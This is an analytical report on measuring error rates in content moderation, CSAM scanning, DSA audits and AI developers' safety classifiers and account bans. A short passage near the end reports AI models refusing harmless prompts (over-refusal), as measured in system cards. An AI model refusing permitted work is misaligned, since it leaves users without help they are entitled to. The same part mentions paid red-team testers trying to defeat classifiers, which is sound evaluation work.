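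Facebook listed less than 1% as many items as YouTube because it counted only complaints made through its NetzDG form, which users had trouble finding. It left out illegal posts that people reported with the ordinary button. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. Facebook's 21% therefore covers only complaints from the few people who found the form.

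A 2021 amendment made the law's required reports more useful for measuring error. It let both the author of a post and the person who had complained about it ask the network to review its decision, and it required the reports to include the number of reviews and reversals. These figures give a reversal rate, but people choose which decisions to appeal, so the rate may not represent all decisions. Networks also had to describe their detection software, including its training data and how they checked its output, but they didn't have to publish the results of those checks.

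The DSA replaced most of the NetzDG in May 2024. The NetzDG figures still record how platforms handled complaints about illegal posts, but they include no measure of accuracy that researchers could extend with DSA data.

### India and the United Kingdom

India's 2021 IT rules require social media services with more than five million registered users in the country to report every month. The reports cover complaints, the action taken on them, and the number of items removed through automated monitoring.

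WhatsApp's first report covered 15 May to 15 June 2021. It listed about 2 million banned Indian accounts and 345 complaints to the company's Indian grievance officer, 63 of which led to action. These complaints are a poor basis for estimating how many bans were mistaken, because they came through one little-used channel and users could also contest a ban in the app. Even if WhatsApp had restored an account in all 63 cases, that would be only 0.003% of the bans, which is implausibly low as an error rate.

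Meta's Indian reports for Facebook and Instagram add a "proactive rate", the share of items acted on that the company found before a user reported them. This rate rises when users report fewer violations, so it can be high even when recall is low, though the two are easily confused. The harassment classifier from the earlier example correctly removed 400 comments and missed 600, a recall of 40%. If users reported 20 of the missed comments and the platform deleted them, the proactive rate would be 400 out of 420, or 95%.

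The Indian rules say that services should review their automated tools for accuracy, fairness and bias. But the monthly report doesn't have to include the findings, so companies can keep the most relevant figures private.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act leaves more to the regulator, Ofcom, which tells the largest services in a yearly notice what their transparency reports must contain. Ofcom could use these notices to ask about detection software in more detail than the DSA template does, but the act itself doesn't require services to report an error rate. A legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2025 delayed the register of services that have to report, so the UK has no series of reports comparable to Germany's.

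British services also have a new duty in 2026 to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this duty is separate from Ofcom's codes, which recommend that some file-sharing and storage services match files against known abuse material. The new duty will produce a count of reports to the police, but such counts are a poor guide to software errors, as German police data illustrate.

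### The EU's message-scanning rules

EU privacy law normally protects the confidentiality of emails and chat messages, even from the companies that carry them. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 made a temporary exception for services that look for CSAM or for adults soliciting children (grooming). Scanning was voluntary, but a company that relied on the exception had to publish yearly figures, including figures on its errors.

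The regulation expired on 3 April 2026, a week after the European Parliament rejected an extension, according to *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) from Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, took effect at the end of July and applies until 3 April 2028. Services may therefore scan messages again, except in end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

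The text published by the Council of the European Union still requires companies to report "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)". It also forbids them to report suspected new CSAM or grooming to the authorities before a person has confirmed it. The Commission had three months, until the end of October 2026, to adopt a new reporting form, and companies must file their first reports by the end of January 2027.

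Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced in April that they would keep scanning after the exception lapsed, according to Agence Europe's *four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. They may never publish error figures for the nearly four months between the lapse and the new regulation, because the new reporting duty covers only scanning under that regulation.

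### Matching known images and classifying new ones

To find copies of known images, a service turns each file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of confirmed CSAM. MD5 hashes match only exact copies, so cropping the picture is enough to avoid detection. Perceptual hashes, such as those of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match pictures that someone has resized, cropped or put through a filter. Neither method can find an image that nobody has added to the list.

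Finding new images requires a classifier, and other classifiers score conversations for signs of grooming. Here too, a lower threshold catches more abuse but flags more innocent messages.

Classifiers are likely to matter more, because the hash of a newly generated AI image isn't on any list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects most companies' reports, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. Grooming reports to NCMEC concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.

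The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. It also reports that a classifier from Thorn, a US non-profit that develops detection tools, can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But these are different measures, and the formula for precision implies that both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the tested files are CSAM.

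Private messages contain far less. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified just over 32,000 as CSAM, or about 2.7 per million. If a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% scanned a million items of this kind and found all the CSAM, it would flag about three items correctly and 1,000 wrongly, a precision of roughly 0.3%.

Microsoft's figure leaves out whatever the company missed, so the true share is higher. But even if it were ten times as high, precision would be under 3%, so the 99% doesn't apply to scanning ordinary messages. Thorn's figures still don't show that classifiers are useless for this purpose, because a service can raise the threshold or use the classifier only on accounts that already look suspicious, and it can have people check every flag.

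The 1 in 50 billion is also a false positive rate, and even in hash matching, errors seem to be more common than that. In 2023, Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 hash matches. If Google's tools were as reliable as PhotoDNA, the company would have had to scan about 900 billion files to get 18 chance matches between unrelated pictures. More likely, the list contained some images that Google's reviewers did not consider CSAM. In that case, the software matched the files correctly, and either the list was wrong or the reviewers disagreed with the people who compiled it.

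### What the standard form asks for

The form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) defines the error rate as the share of flagged items that turn out "upon human review" not to be online child sexual abuse. This is one minus precision, with the company's own reviewers supplying the reference labels. Companies must calculate the rate separately for known material, new material and grooming. The DSA template requires less because it includes no formula.

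However, the formula can understate the error rate because it divides by everything the software flagged, including items nobody reviewed. Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 known images, and reviewers check 1,000 of them at random and disagree with the software on 10. That is 1% of the images they checked, but the formula gives an error rate of 0.01%. The form also includes the number of items people reviewed, so a reader could correct the figure.

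The categories are also easy to misread. For known material, an image that shows abuse still counts as an error if it is not the one on the list. For grooming, the form counts accounts instead of messages, and it combines accounts that may have solicited a child with the accounts of the children they may have approached.

The form doesn't cover missed abuse. A company could lower its error rate by raising its thresholds until the software flagged only the clearest cases, and the form would not show how many children this left unprotected.

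### What the companies reported

The European Commission adopted the form in November 2024, and none of the five companies used it for their 2024 reports, arguing that it had come too late in the year. They calculated their error figures as follows:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers rejected |
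| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | "Insufficient" data |

Google's figures come closest to the definition, but they cover only hash matching, not the classifiers Google also uses. The numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the improvement between the two years.

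LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, but it calculated this by dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. It scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one image, so even a proper review would have provided almost no information about its error rate.

Meta's figure matters most because Meta accounted for more than 99% of the cases. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes software that matches photos and videos in unencrypted Messenger and Instagram messages with known CSAM. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million actions in 2024 and won about 1,800 of those appeals. Meta counted every uncontested action as correct. As with appeals under the DSA, some or all of the uncontested actions could be errors, so the true share of errors could be anywhere from 0.12% to 95%.

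The upper end is not realistic for hash matching. But people wrongly accused of sharing CSAM may not contest the decision if they fear drawing the attention of the police. Meta could give a much better figure, since it has reviewers audit a sample of matches every day, but it doesn't publish their findings.

Yubo's 20% comes from a harder task, detecting grooming. Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* states that moderators took no action in about a fifth of the cases its software flagged in 2023. Yubo had changed its policy on the enticement of children that year and warned that the figure could worsen until moderators had mastered the new rules. Some of the 20% may therefore be moderators' mistakes, or worrying conversations that didn't meet Yubo's definition.

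Yubo's complaint figures are less reliable than they look. The Commission lists 1,159 complaints to the company for 2023 and only 31 for 2024. For 2023, Yubo reported 8,400 appeals worldwide and estimated that 23% concerned EU accounts and 60% concerned CSAM or grooming. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,159, so the Commission's figure seems to be based on two rough estimates.

Microsoft's missing figure is hard to excuse. It scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and has people review matches, so it should know how many matches they reject. It did disclose that it reversed initial decisions connected with 34 items.

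Snap was not among the five, but it published a report for 2025, the first full year the form existed. Snap's *European Union Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA) Media Scanning Report* (2026) lists 189,057 flagged items, 61,774 enforcements and 12,246 appeals, of which 1,012 (8.26%) led to an enforcement being overturned. It does not give an error rate as the form defines it.

The other 127,283 flagged items cannot be treated as false positives, because Snap leaves out items it acted on under other rules, such as those on adult nudity, and one enforcement may cover several files from the same account. Snap also combines hash matching with a Google classifier for new images, so even a correct total would not show which of the two made the mistakes.

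### What the Commission could conclude

The European Commission concluded that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags. This is probably right for hash matching, but there is little evidence for it. Meta's figure doesn't come from human review, Microsoft had no human review, and LinkedIn had nothing to review. The remaining evidence is Google's 3,410 hash matches over two years and Yubo's grooming cases. Moderators confirmed 80% and then 87% of Yubo's cases. The Commission calls the 87% an "accuracy rate", although its own explanation shows that the figure is precision.

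The report draws no conclusions from the complaints, because companies didn't explain what the complaints covered or why they restored items. It also could not establish how many children police identified, or how many offenders courts convicted, as a result of scanning, because many countries don't record what started an investigation. Germany's figure of 19,344 identified children in 2024, for example, includes cases unrelated to the internet.

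Even the number of reports is uncertain. Member states counted 708,894 reports in 2024, while NCMEC counted 950,817 concerning the EU. Greece listed 123, but NCMEC counted 16,737 for the country. Portugal and Spain sent no figures for that year. The Commission's first review, in December 2023, had encountered similar gaps.

The law also required the Commission to assess whether scanning is proportionate, which means weighing the protection of children against everyone's privacy. It said the data were insufficient for a definitive answer, but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The absence of such indications is weak evidence that scanning is proportionate, because the companies disclosed so little about errors.

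### Why police figures are not false positive rates

Police data seem to offer the outside judgment that the companies' reports lack. Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and its federal police, the BKA, found that 99,375 (48.3%) were not criminally relevant under German law. This figure and Meta's 0.12% measure different things, so the gap between them does not prove that the companies hide nearly all their mistakes.

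Companies flag images under their own rules and report them to an American organisation, but the BKA assesses the reports under German criminal law. Many services forbid sexual images of anyone under 18. German law treats images of 14- to 17-year-olds separately from those of younger children, and exempts some pictures that teenagers make for personal use with the consent of everyone shown. Software can correctly flag such a picture under a company's rules and still produce a report that the BKA sets aside. Sweden likewise told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't describe crimes under Swedish law.

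After software or a user finds an item, the company decides what to send to NCMEC, NCMEC forwards the report, and the BKA examines it. If the report lacks the file or the information needed to interpret it, the police may be unable to establish a crime even though the software flagged the item correctly.

Most of NCMEC's 2024 reports concerning the EU did not come from the services that the scanning rules were mainly written for. Chat, messaging and email services accounted for only 36% of them. Another 41% came from social media and gaming platforms, which include public posts as well as built-in chats. Some of these reports began with a user's complaint, so software did not find the material.

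An invented breakdown of 1,000 reports shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| Why the police set the report aside | Reports |
|---|---|
| The image was harmless | 20 |
| The image broke the company's rule but not national law | 250 |
| The report contained too little to establish a crime | 210 |
| Total | 480 |

The police would set aside 48% of the reports, although the software was wrong in only 2%. All of that 48% could also be harmless holiday photos. The BKA's total fits both cases, so telling them apart would require the reasons for each decision.

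Danish figures show that police statistics can also shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Denmark received 7,556 reports and opened 2,474 cases in 2022. In 2024, it received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases, so cases fell from about 33% of reports to 19%. The software might have become less accurate, but the police may also have been unable to open more cases as reports increased. One case can also cover several reports about the same person.

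The BKA's figure is still important because it shows how many reports the police had to examine without finding a crime. Each of those reports may have exposed someone's private pictures to strangers. The police work and the possible loss of privacy matter whether the cause was a classifier, a company's rule or an incomplete report.

### How companies and critics read the figures

The companies mostly defend hash matching. In Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, a statement published when the old rules expired, the technology companies describe it as a widely used way to disrupt "real, ongoing harm to victims and survivors". Google's own error figures support the view that hash matching is accurate, at least for known images, but they don't support the same confidence in classifiers for new images or grooming. Of the five companies, only Yubo reported error rates for such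 classifiers, and its rates were much higher.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of scanning, reads the same report as an admission of failure. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he objects to making the rules permanent when the Commission itself considers the data insufficient to judge proportionality. That objection is well founded, as is his criticism of Microsoft for not providing an error rate.

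Patrick Breyer's use of Yubo's figures is less convincing. He argues that error rates of 13–20% mean companies flag thousands of innocent users and may wrongly report them to the police. Yubo identified 6,780 grooming cases in the EU in 2023. If its software had found all of them and 20% of its flags were wrong, it would have flagged about 1,700 cases wrongly that year, and roughly 560 in 2024. So "thousands" is about right for the two years combined. But moderators took no action in these cases, so Yubo presumably didn't report them to the police, and the harm was that a moderator read a private conversation without good reason.

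The Commission noted that the statistics leave out human review because they describe the software before reviewers correct its mistakes, so the reports that companies send to NCMEC should contain fewer errors than the figures suggest. Breyer takes the remark to mean nearly the opposite, that the software is even less accurate than the figures suggest. Meta's figure is an exception because it depends on which users appealed. The real error rate of its matching may be well above 0.12%, and the results of Meta's daily audits would show the difference.

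## Who checks the published figures

Outsiders can't see internal checks such as Meta's daily audits of its matches. The DSA also requires independent auditors to examine every year whether each very large platform complies with the act, including the duty to publish accuracy figures. In the 2024 and 2025 audits, they mostly checked whether platforms had published the figures, and there is little sign that they tested whether the figures were right.

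### How the yearly audit works

Under Article 37, each platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, charge a fee that depends on the result, or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Few firms qualify, and in the first round, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY audited about half of the 19 services, while Deloitte and KPMG audited most of the others.

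The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" that it complied but should improve something, and "negative" that it did not comply. The auditor can also decline to give an opinion if evidence is lacking. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then publish a reply explaining which recommendations it will follow.

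Google objects to the rule on overall opinions in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). EY gave negative opinions on 21 of the 352 duties (6%) it audited across five Google services, and all five services received a negative overall opinion. Google has a point, because the overall result hardly distinguishes between services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion that year.

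Auditors must give "reasonable assurance", which means they are confident enough to state that the information is materially correct. The EU's audit rules require them to assess whether transparency reports are "free from material error or omission", but don't define a material error. The platforms also interpret their own duties and set the benchmarks for the audit. In EY's audit report on Google Play, for example, Google lists "making legal interpretations" among its responsibilities. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the more useful disclosures, since readers can at least see what the auditor measured against.

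For Google's services, EY treated an error as material if it exceeded 5%. That threshold is too coarse for accuracy figures. If EY accepted a 5% error in YouTube's later precision figure of 0.9627 for ads, true precision could be as low as 0.915, which would mean that 8.5% of actions were wrong instead of 3.7%. EY can treat smaller errors as material on qualitative grounds, but it doesn't have to.

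### What auditors did with the accuracy figures

Suppose a platform reports a precision of 0.97 because its reviewers agreed with 970 of 1,000 sampled removals. An auditor can confirm that the report contains the figure, recount the agreements in the platform's files, or have other people judge the 1,000 items again. A recount would catch an arithmetic mistake, but only a second judgment would show that the reviewers had agreed with the removals too readily.

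BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers August 2024 to June 2025, gives a positive opinion on X's compliance with the duties to publish transparency reports and to break down the figures by language. It lists no recalculation and no sample of moderation decisions for either duty. For the duty to publish, it lists 11 steps, all of which consist of asking X or looking at what X had published. None mentions accuracy or error rates, although the legal text printed above the steps requires both. For the language breakdown, BDO looked at X's transparency report and "ascertained" that it had accuracy indicators for every official language.

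These steps could not have revealed a wrong number. They also did not ensure that the breakdown would continue. According to Trujillo and colleagues, X's report for the second half of 2025 gave accuracy figures for only seven languages.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It found that X's report contained no error rates or safeguards for automated systems, and that X "declined to engage in a live discussion" about its moderators' qualifications. Yet FTI approved X's submissions to the Transparency Database, even though those submissions included no automated decisions and X had reported 19,828 of them.

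X then replaced FTI with BDO, while most platforms kept their auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have improved its reports, so its better result under BDO doesn't prove that BDO was more lenient. Still, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

The table combines Zornetta's account of the first round with the later documents from BDO and Google. "Partly compliant" is Zornetta's category, not one of the DSA's three opinions.

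| Service | Auditor and year | What the auditor checked or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | FTI, 2024 | No error rates for automated systems | Not compliant |
| X | BDO, 2025 | Accuracy figures published for each language | Positive |
| Facebook, Instagram | EY, 2024 | No accuracy figures by language; miscalculated moderator numbers | Partly compliant |
| YouTube | EY, 2024 | No accuracy figures by language | Partly compliant |
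| YouTube | EY, 2025 | Should report by official language in future | Positive with comments |
| Booking.com | Deloitte, 2024 | Accuracy figures missing for five languages | Not compliant |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte, 2024 | No list of the steps and systems behind the report | No conclusion |
| Zalando | Deloitte, 2024 | Recalculated figures differed from the published ones | Not compliant |

Auditors can sometimes recalculate the published figures. In Zalando's audit, Deloitte applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers. In LinkedIn's audit, Deloitte could not design a test for the figures because it could not trace how the company had produced them.

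EY had recommended that YouTube, Google Play and Google Shopping report figures for each official language by 27 February 2026, when the first reports on the common template were due. In its response to the 2025 finding, Google committed only to considering changes "to the extent necessary and appropriate". YouTube then published its accuracy figures by country. EY had nevertheless found that YouTube complied "in all material respects" with an article that explicitly requires a breakdown by language.

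Meta (2024) announced after its first audit that over 90% of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none were "adverse". By Zornetta's count, Facebook complied fully with 47 duties and partly with five, which gives 90%. But the auditor, EY, gave no verdict on another 14 duties because the European Commission was investigating them. Including them lowers the share to 71%.

"Adverse" is an accountants' term for a severe failing, and the DSA doesn't use it. According to KPMG, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion that year, so Facebook and Instagram must each have had at least one. Meta filled the gap EY had found by including the automation overturn rate for each official language in its report for the first half of 2025.

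### Better opinions and untested subjects

Audit opinions improved in the second round. KPMG reports that negative opinions on Article 15, the basic duty to publish transparency reports, fell from about 31% to 22%. Those on Article 42(2), which requires the language breakdown, fell from 31% to 14%. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it is not a neutral observer.

These percentages don't show that the accuracy figures became more reliable. Auditors gave a "positive with comments" opinion, which counts as compliance, to some platforms whose reports lacked accuracy and error indicators or didn't match their internal data.

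The count also depends on how one classifies the opinions. Zornetta lists three of the 19 services (16%) as not compliant with Article 15 in the first round. Adding the three that were partly compliant brings the share to 32%, close to KPMG's 31%.

Wikipedia had no negative audit opinions in the first round but the highest share of them in the second. Wikipedia is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so a change in how its auditor worked may be the better explanation.

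Auditors also tend to avoid the subjects the Commission is investigating. DSA Observatory describes this as a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG tried to establish through their industry group. FTI broke the norm in its audit of X, while BDO followed it and left ten of X's duties untested. In the first round of audits, EY gave no verdict on whether Facebook and Instagram had filed their database records properly. Readers therefore learn least from the audits about subjects where the regulator already has doubts.

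The 2026 audits are the first that could examine reports that use the common template. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that platforms had not published all of this year's documents by 1 December. They tracked the guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams across 12 services, but not moderation accuracy.

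Their article does include an example of an auditor disagreeing with a platform about substance. The auditor, FTI, rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age verification and found the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission can demand internal information and impose fines, so it could test accuracy figures more thoroughly than an auditor hired by the platform. By KPMG's count in January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. It had closed two investigations with binding commitments and one with a fine. Most of the requests concerned systemic risks. The next most common subjects were recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors.

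The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly because X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. An exhibit listed in the Australian Royal Commission's *Document library* (2026) gives the amount as €120 million and describes the decision as the first of its kind under the DSA. The European Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million, but that case concerned illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

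The preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025 were more relevant to moderation errors, because they covered the complaint system. A senior EU official said the case was also about "moderation that has gone too far", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta denied any breach. Neither the fines nor these findings depended on whether a published precision or recall figure was correct.

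On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met the large platforms, search engines and national regulators to discuss the data. The subjects included the format of the reports, the category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Participants promised to cooperate on publishing "the most accurate data possible". The Commission called monitoring a priority, but its summary contains no new rule or deadline and doesn't mention accuracy indicators.

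### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 lets researchers check the figures without relying on an auditor. They can ask for access to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and the number of likes. They can also apply to a national regulator for internal data, which they would need to study removed posts.

If the regulator approves an application for internal data, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

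The research must help identify systemic risks or assess what platforms do about them. A study of classifier errors should qualify, since the DSA requires platforms to consider their content moderation systems in their risk assessments. The exception for missing data could be a bigger obstacle. Platforms have often told dispute bodies that they could not find the post in question, and they could tell researchers the same.

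The early record on researcher access is poor. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes request forms that were hard to find, narrow eligibility criteria, slow and vague replies, and badly documented data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

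The 2025 audits look better than this record, mainly because auditors had little to test. KPMG found no negative opinions on Article 40 in the audits and noted how limited the testing was. BDO found no requests from regulators or vetted researchers for X's internal data during the whole audit period, but still gave X a "positive with comments" opinion because X had a procedure for handling such requests. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules on access, so these audits show little about how the system works today.

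### Comparing reports, records and internal data

Tessa and colleagues propose two checks that would connect these sources. In the first, software recalculates each total in a transparency report from the platform's records in the Transparency Database and flags any differences. They wrote the proposal before the first reports on the common template came out, so it includes tools for extracting tables from PDF files. Machine-readable reports make that step much easier. Trujillo and colleagues have since compared the two sources on a large scale.

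For the second check, regulators or researchers would use Article 40 to obtain the moderated content and its metadata from the platform. AI tools would sort the content by type of violation. The checkers would then work out what statement of reasons the platform should have filed for each item and compare it with the one in the database.

In an invented example, a platform reports that it removed 10,000 comments for hate speech in March. The database has 9,200 matching records, so the first check finds a gap of 800. The platform's internal data contain 10,400 removals, so the second check finds that the database is missing 1,200 records and the report undercounts removals by 400. Even if all three figures were 10,400, half of the removed comments could still be harmless.

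The AI tools in the second check might catch some wrongful removals, but they would also flag correct ones by mistake. Suppose the platform was wrong about 24 of 1,000 removals and the tools misjudge 5% of items. They would flag about 23 of the 24 wrongful removals and about 49 correct ones, so roughly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. People would have to review the flags. The check also doesn't cover violations that the platform failed to remove.

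Zornetta wants the first check to become a routine part of the audit. Platforms would have to document how the totals in their reports correspond to their database records, and auditors would have to verify this. She also suggests automated comparisons for smaller platforms, which don't need a yearly audit. These changes would expose careless reporting, but the platform supplies both the totals and the records, so a platform that consistently mislabels its decisions would still pass.

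### The test that is still missing

No published audit or study appears to have checked the precision a very large platform reported by having independent people review a random sample of its automated decisions.

Three efforts come close to checking the published figures, but none does so fully. Singh and colleagues judged Bluesky's labelled posts again, but Bluesky is too small to need an audit under Article 37, and they were not testing a precision figure from a DSA report. The Appeals Centre judges large platforms' decisions for itself, but only in cases that users or campaign groups bring. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's transparency reports with its audit and with more than 32 million database records, but does not judge the posts again.

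Auditors could run the missing test under the existing rules. Platforms must give them access to the necessary data and may not interfere with how they draw samples. To check TikTok's stated precision of 97.6%, an auditor could draw 1,000 automated removals at random and have three independent reviewers judge each one by TikTok's own rules. At two minutes each, the 3,000 judgments would take 100 hours. If the stated precision is right, the reviewers should find about 15 to 34 mistakes. If they found 60, TikTok would have to explain why its own reviewers had accepted so many of those removals.

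## How to audit safety classifiers on deployed AI models

AI developers also use classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous help from their models. An auditor could re-review a random sample of the classifiers' decisions, as with TikTok's removals. This would be harder for AI models because the conversations are private and serious misuse is probably much rarer than hate speech. The figures developers highlight show how often classifiers intervene and how many accounts the companies ban, but not how many of those decisions were wrong.

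### What a safety classifier does

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic released in June 2026, how a certain toxin affects nerve cells. A smaller model, the safety classifier, scores the request. If the score is above the threshold, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback". The student still gets an answer, so a mistaken fallback harms the user less than a mistaken post deletion or account closure.

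*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system, tested at Anthropic, in which a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which decided whether to block. An audit of such a system has to cover both stages, because the second cannot catch misuse that the first fails to escalate. If the first stage escalates 98% of misuse and the second flags 97% of the misuse it receives, overall recall is about 95%, but an auditor who sampled only the escalated traffic would measure 97%.

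Classifier flags can also lead to action against accounts. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cybersecurity models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a business customer doesn't send a separate identifier for each of its users, the whole organisation can lose access, so one wrong decision could affect thousands of people.

A model can also refuse a request without any classifier. System cards, which developers publish with new models, often report "over-refusal", meaning refusals of harmless test prompts. Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5 among the best recent models on this measure. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but refused more of the harmless ones too. These results mostly describe how models behave on chosen prompts, so they are a poor guide to classifier errors on real traffic.

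### What developers publish about errors

Anthropic has published several figures on how often its classifiers step in:

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers from 2025 | 0.38% | Share of real traffic refused |
| New classifiers, January 2026 | 0.05% | Share of real traffic flagged in a trial run that blocked nothing |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Below 5% | Sessions in which safeguards stepped in |
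| Fable 5 biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks compared with before |

The percentages include correct flags as well as mistakes, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic the classifiers flagged wrongly. They don't measure recall, so a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic could be catching all the misuse or none of it.

The units also differ. A session can contain many exchanges, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges independently, it will flag about 2% of harmless sessions with 20 exchanges each. The "less than 5%" that Anthropic gave at Fable's launch therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, and the two figures also describe different safeguards.

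Most of the 85% drop in biology fallbacks probably came from fewer false positives, since Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. But fallbacks can also drop because a classifier misses more harmful content. Anthropic checked that the retrained version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could be used for good or harm), which is reassuring but doesn't measure recall.

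For later models, Anthropic has said more about the direction of change than about its size. The Fable 5.1 system card states that the model's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more capable in cybersecurity.

Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms and misses on different material. They set the thresholds of some classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the flag rate fixed in advance, a weaker classifier would differ only in having lower recall. To measure misses, they used internal test examples and paid testers who tried to defeat the system. The testers' results matter for security, but they don't show what share of real misuse the classifiers catch.

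OpenAI also warned of false alarms when it introduced classifiers for suspicious cyber activity, saying they might affect legitimate developers and security workers while it adjusted them. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported fewer unnecessary refusals than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested both models on difficult requests, some drawn from real use, so the comparison doesn't give an error rate for ordinary requests.

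### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with older editions of the same page, including *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as repeated by No AI Lockout, a campaign about lost accounts. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

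| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

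Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have started to ban a kind of account on which its systems make more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. As with platforms, the appeals do little to narrow down the error rate. Even if Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from 0.37% to 96.9% of the bans in that half-year could have been wrong.

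The ban count also differs from a count of classifier flags, because Anthropic says it bans accounts that are created from unsupported locations or break its terms of service. In August 2025, its explanation of the ban count mentioned only its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The older and newer totals may therefore count different things, although the wording changed before the big increase.

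Anthropic's child-safety figures are more useful than Snap's in one respect, because they separate two kinds of software. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 12,614 reports based on matches with known images and 2,018 based on a classifier for new ones. It publishes no error figure for either, and these two categories and a third add up to 254 fewer reports than its total of 15,079.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. In an earlier child-safety report, OpenAI said that several reports can concern the same user or piece of content, so the number of reports isn't the number of separate cases.

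### AI services under the DSA

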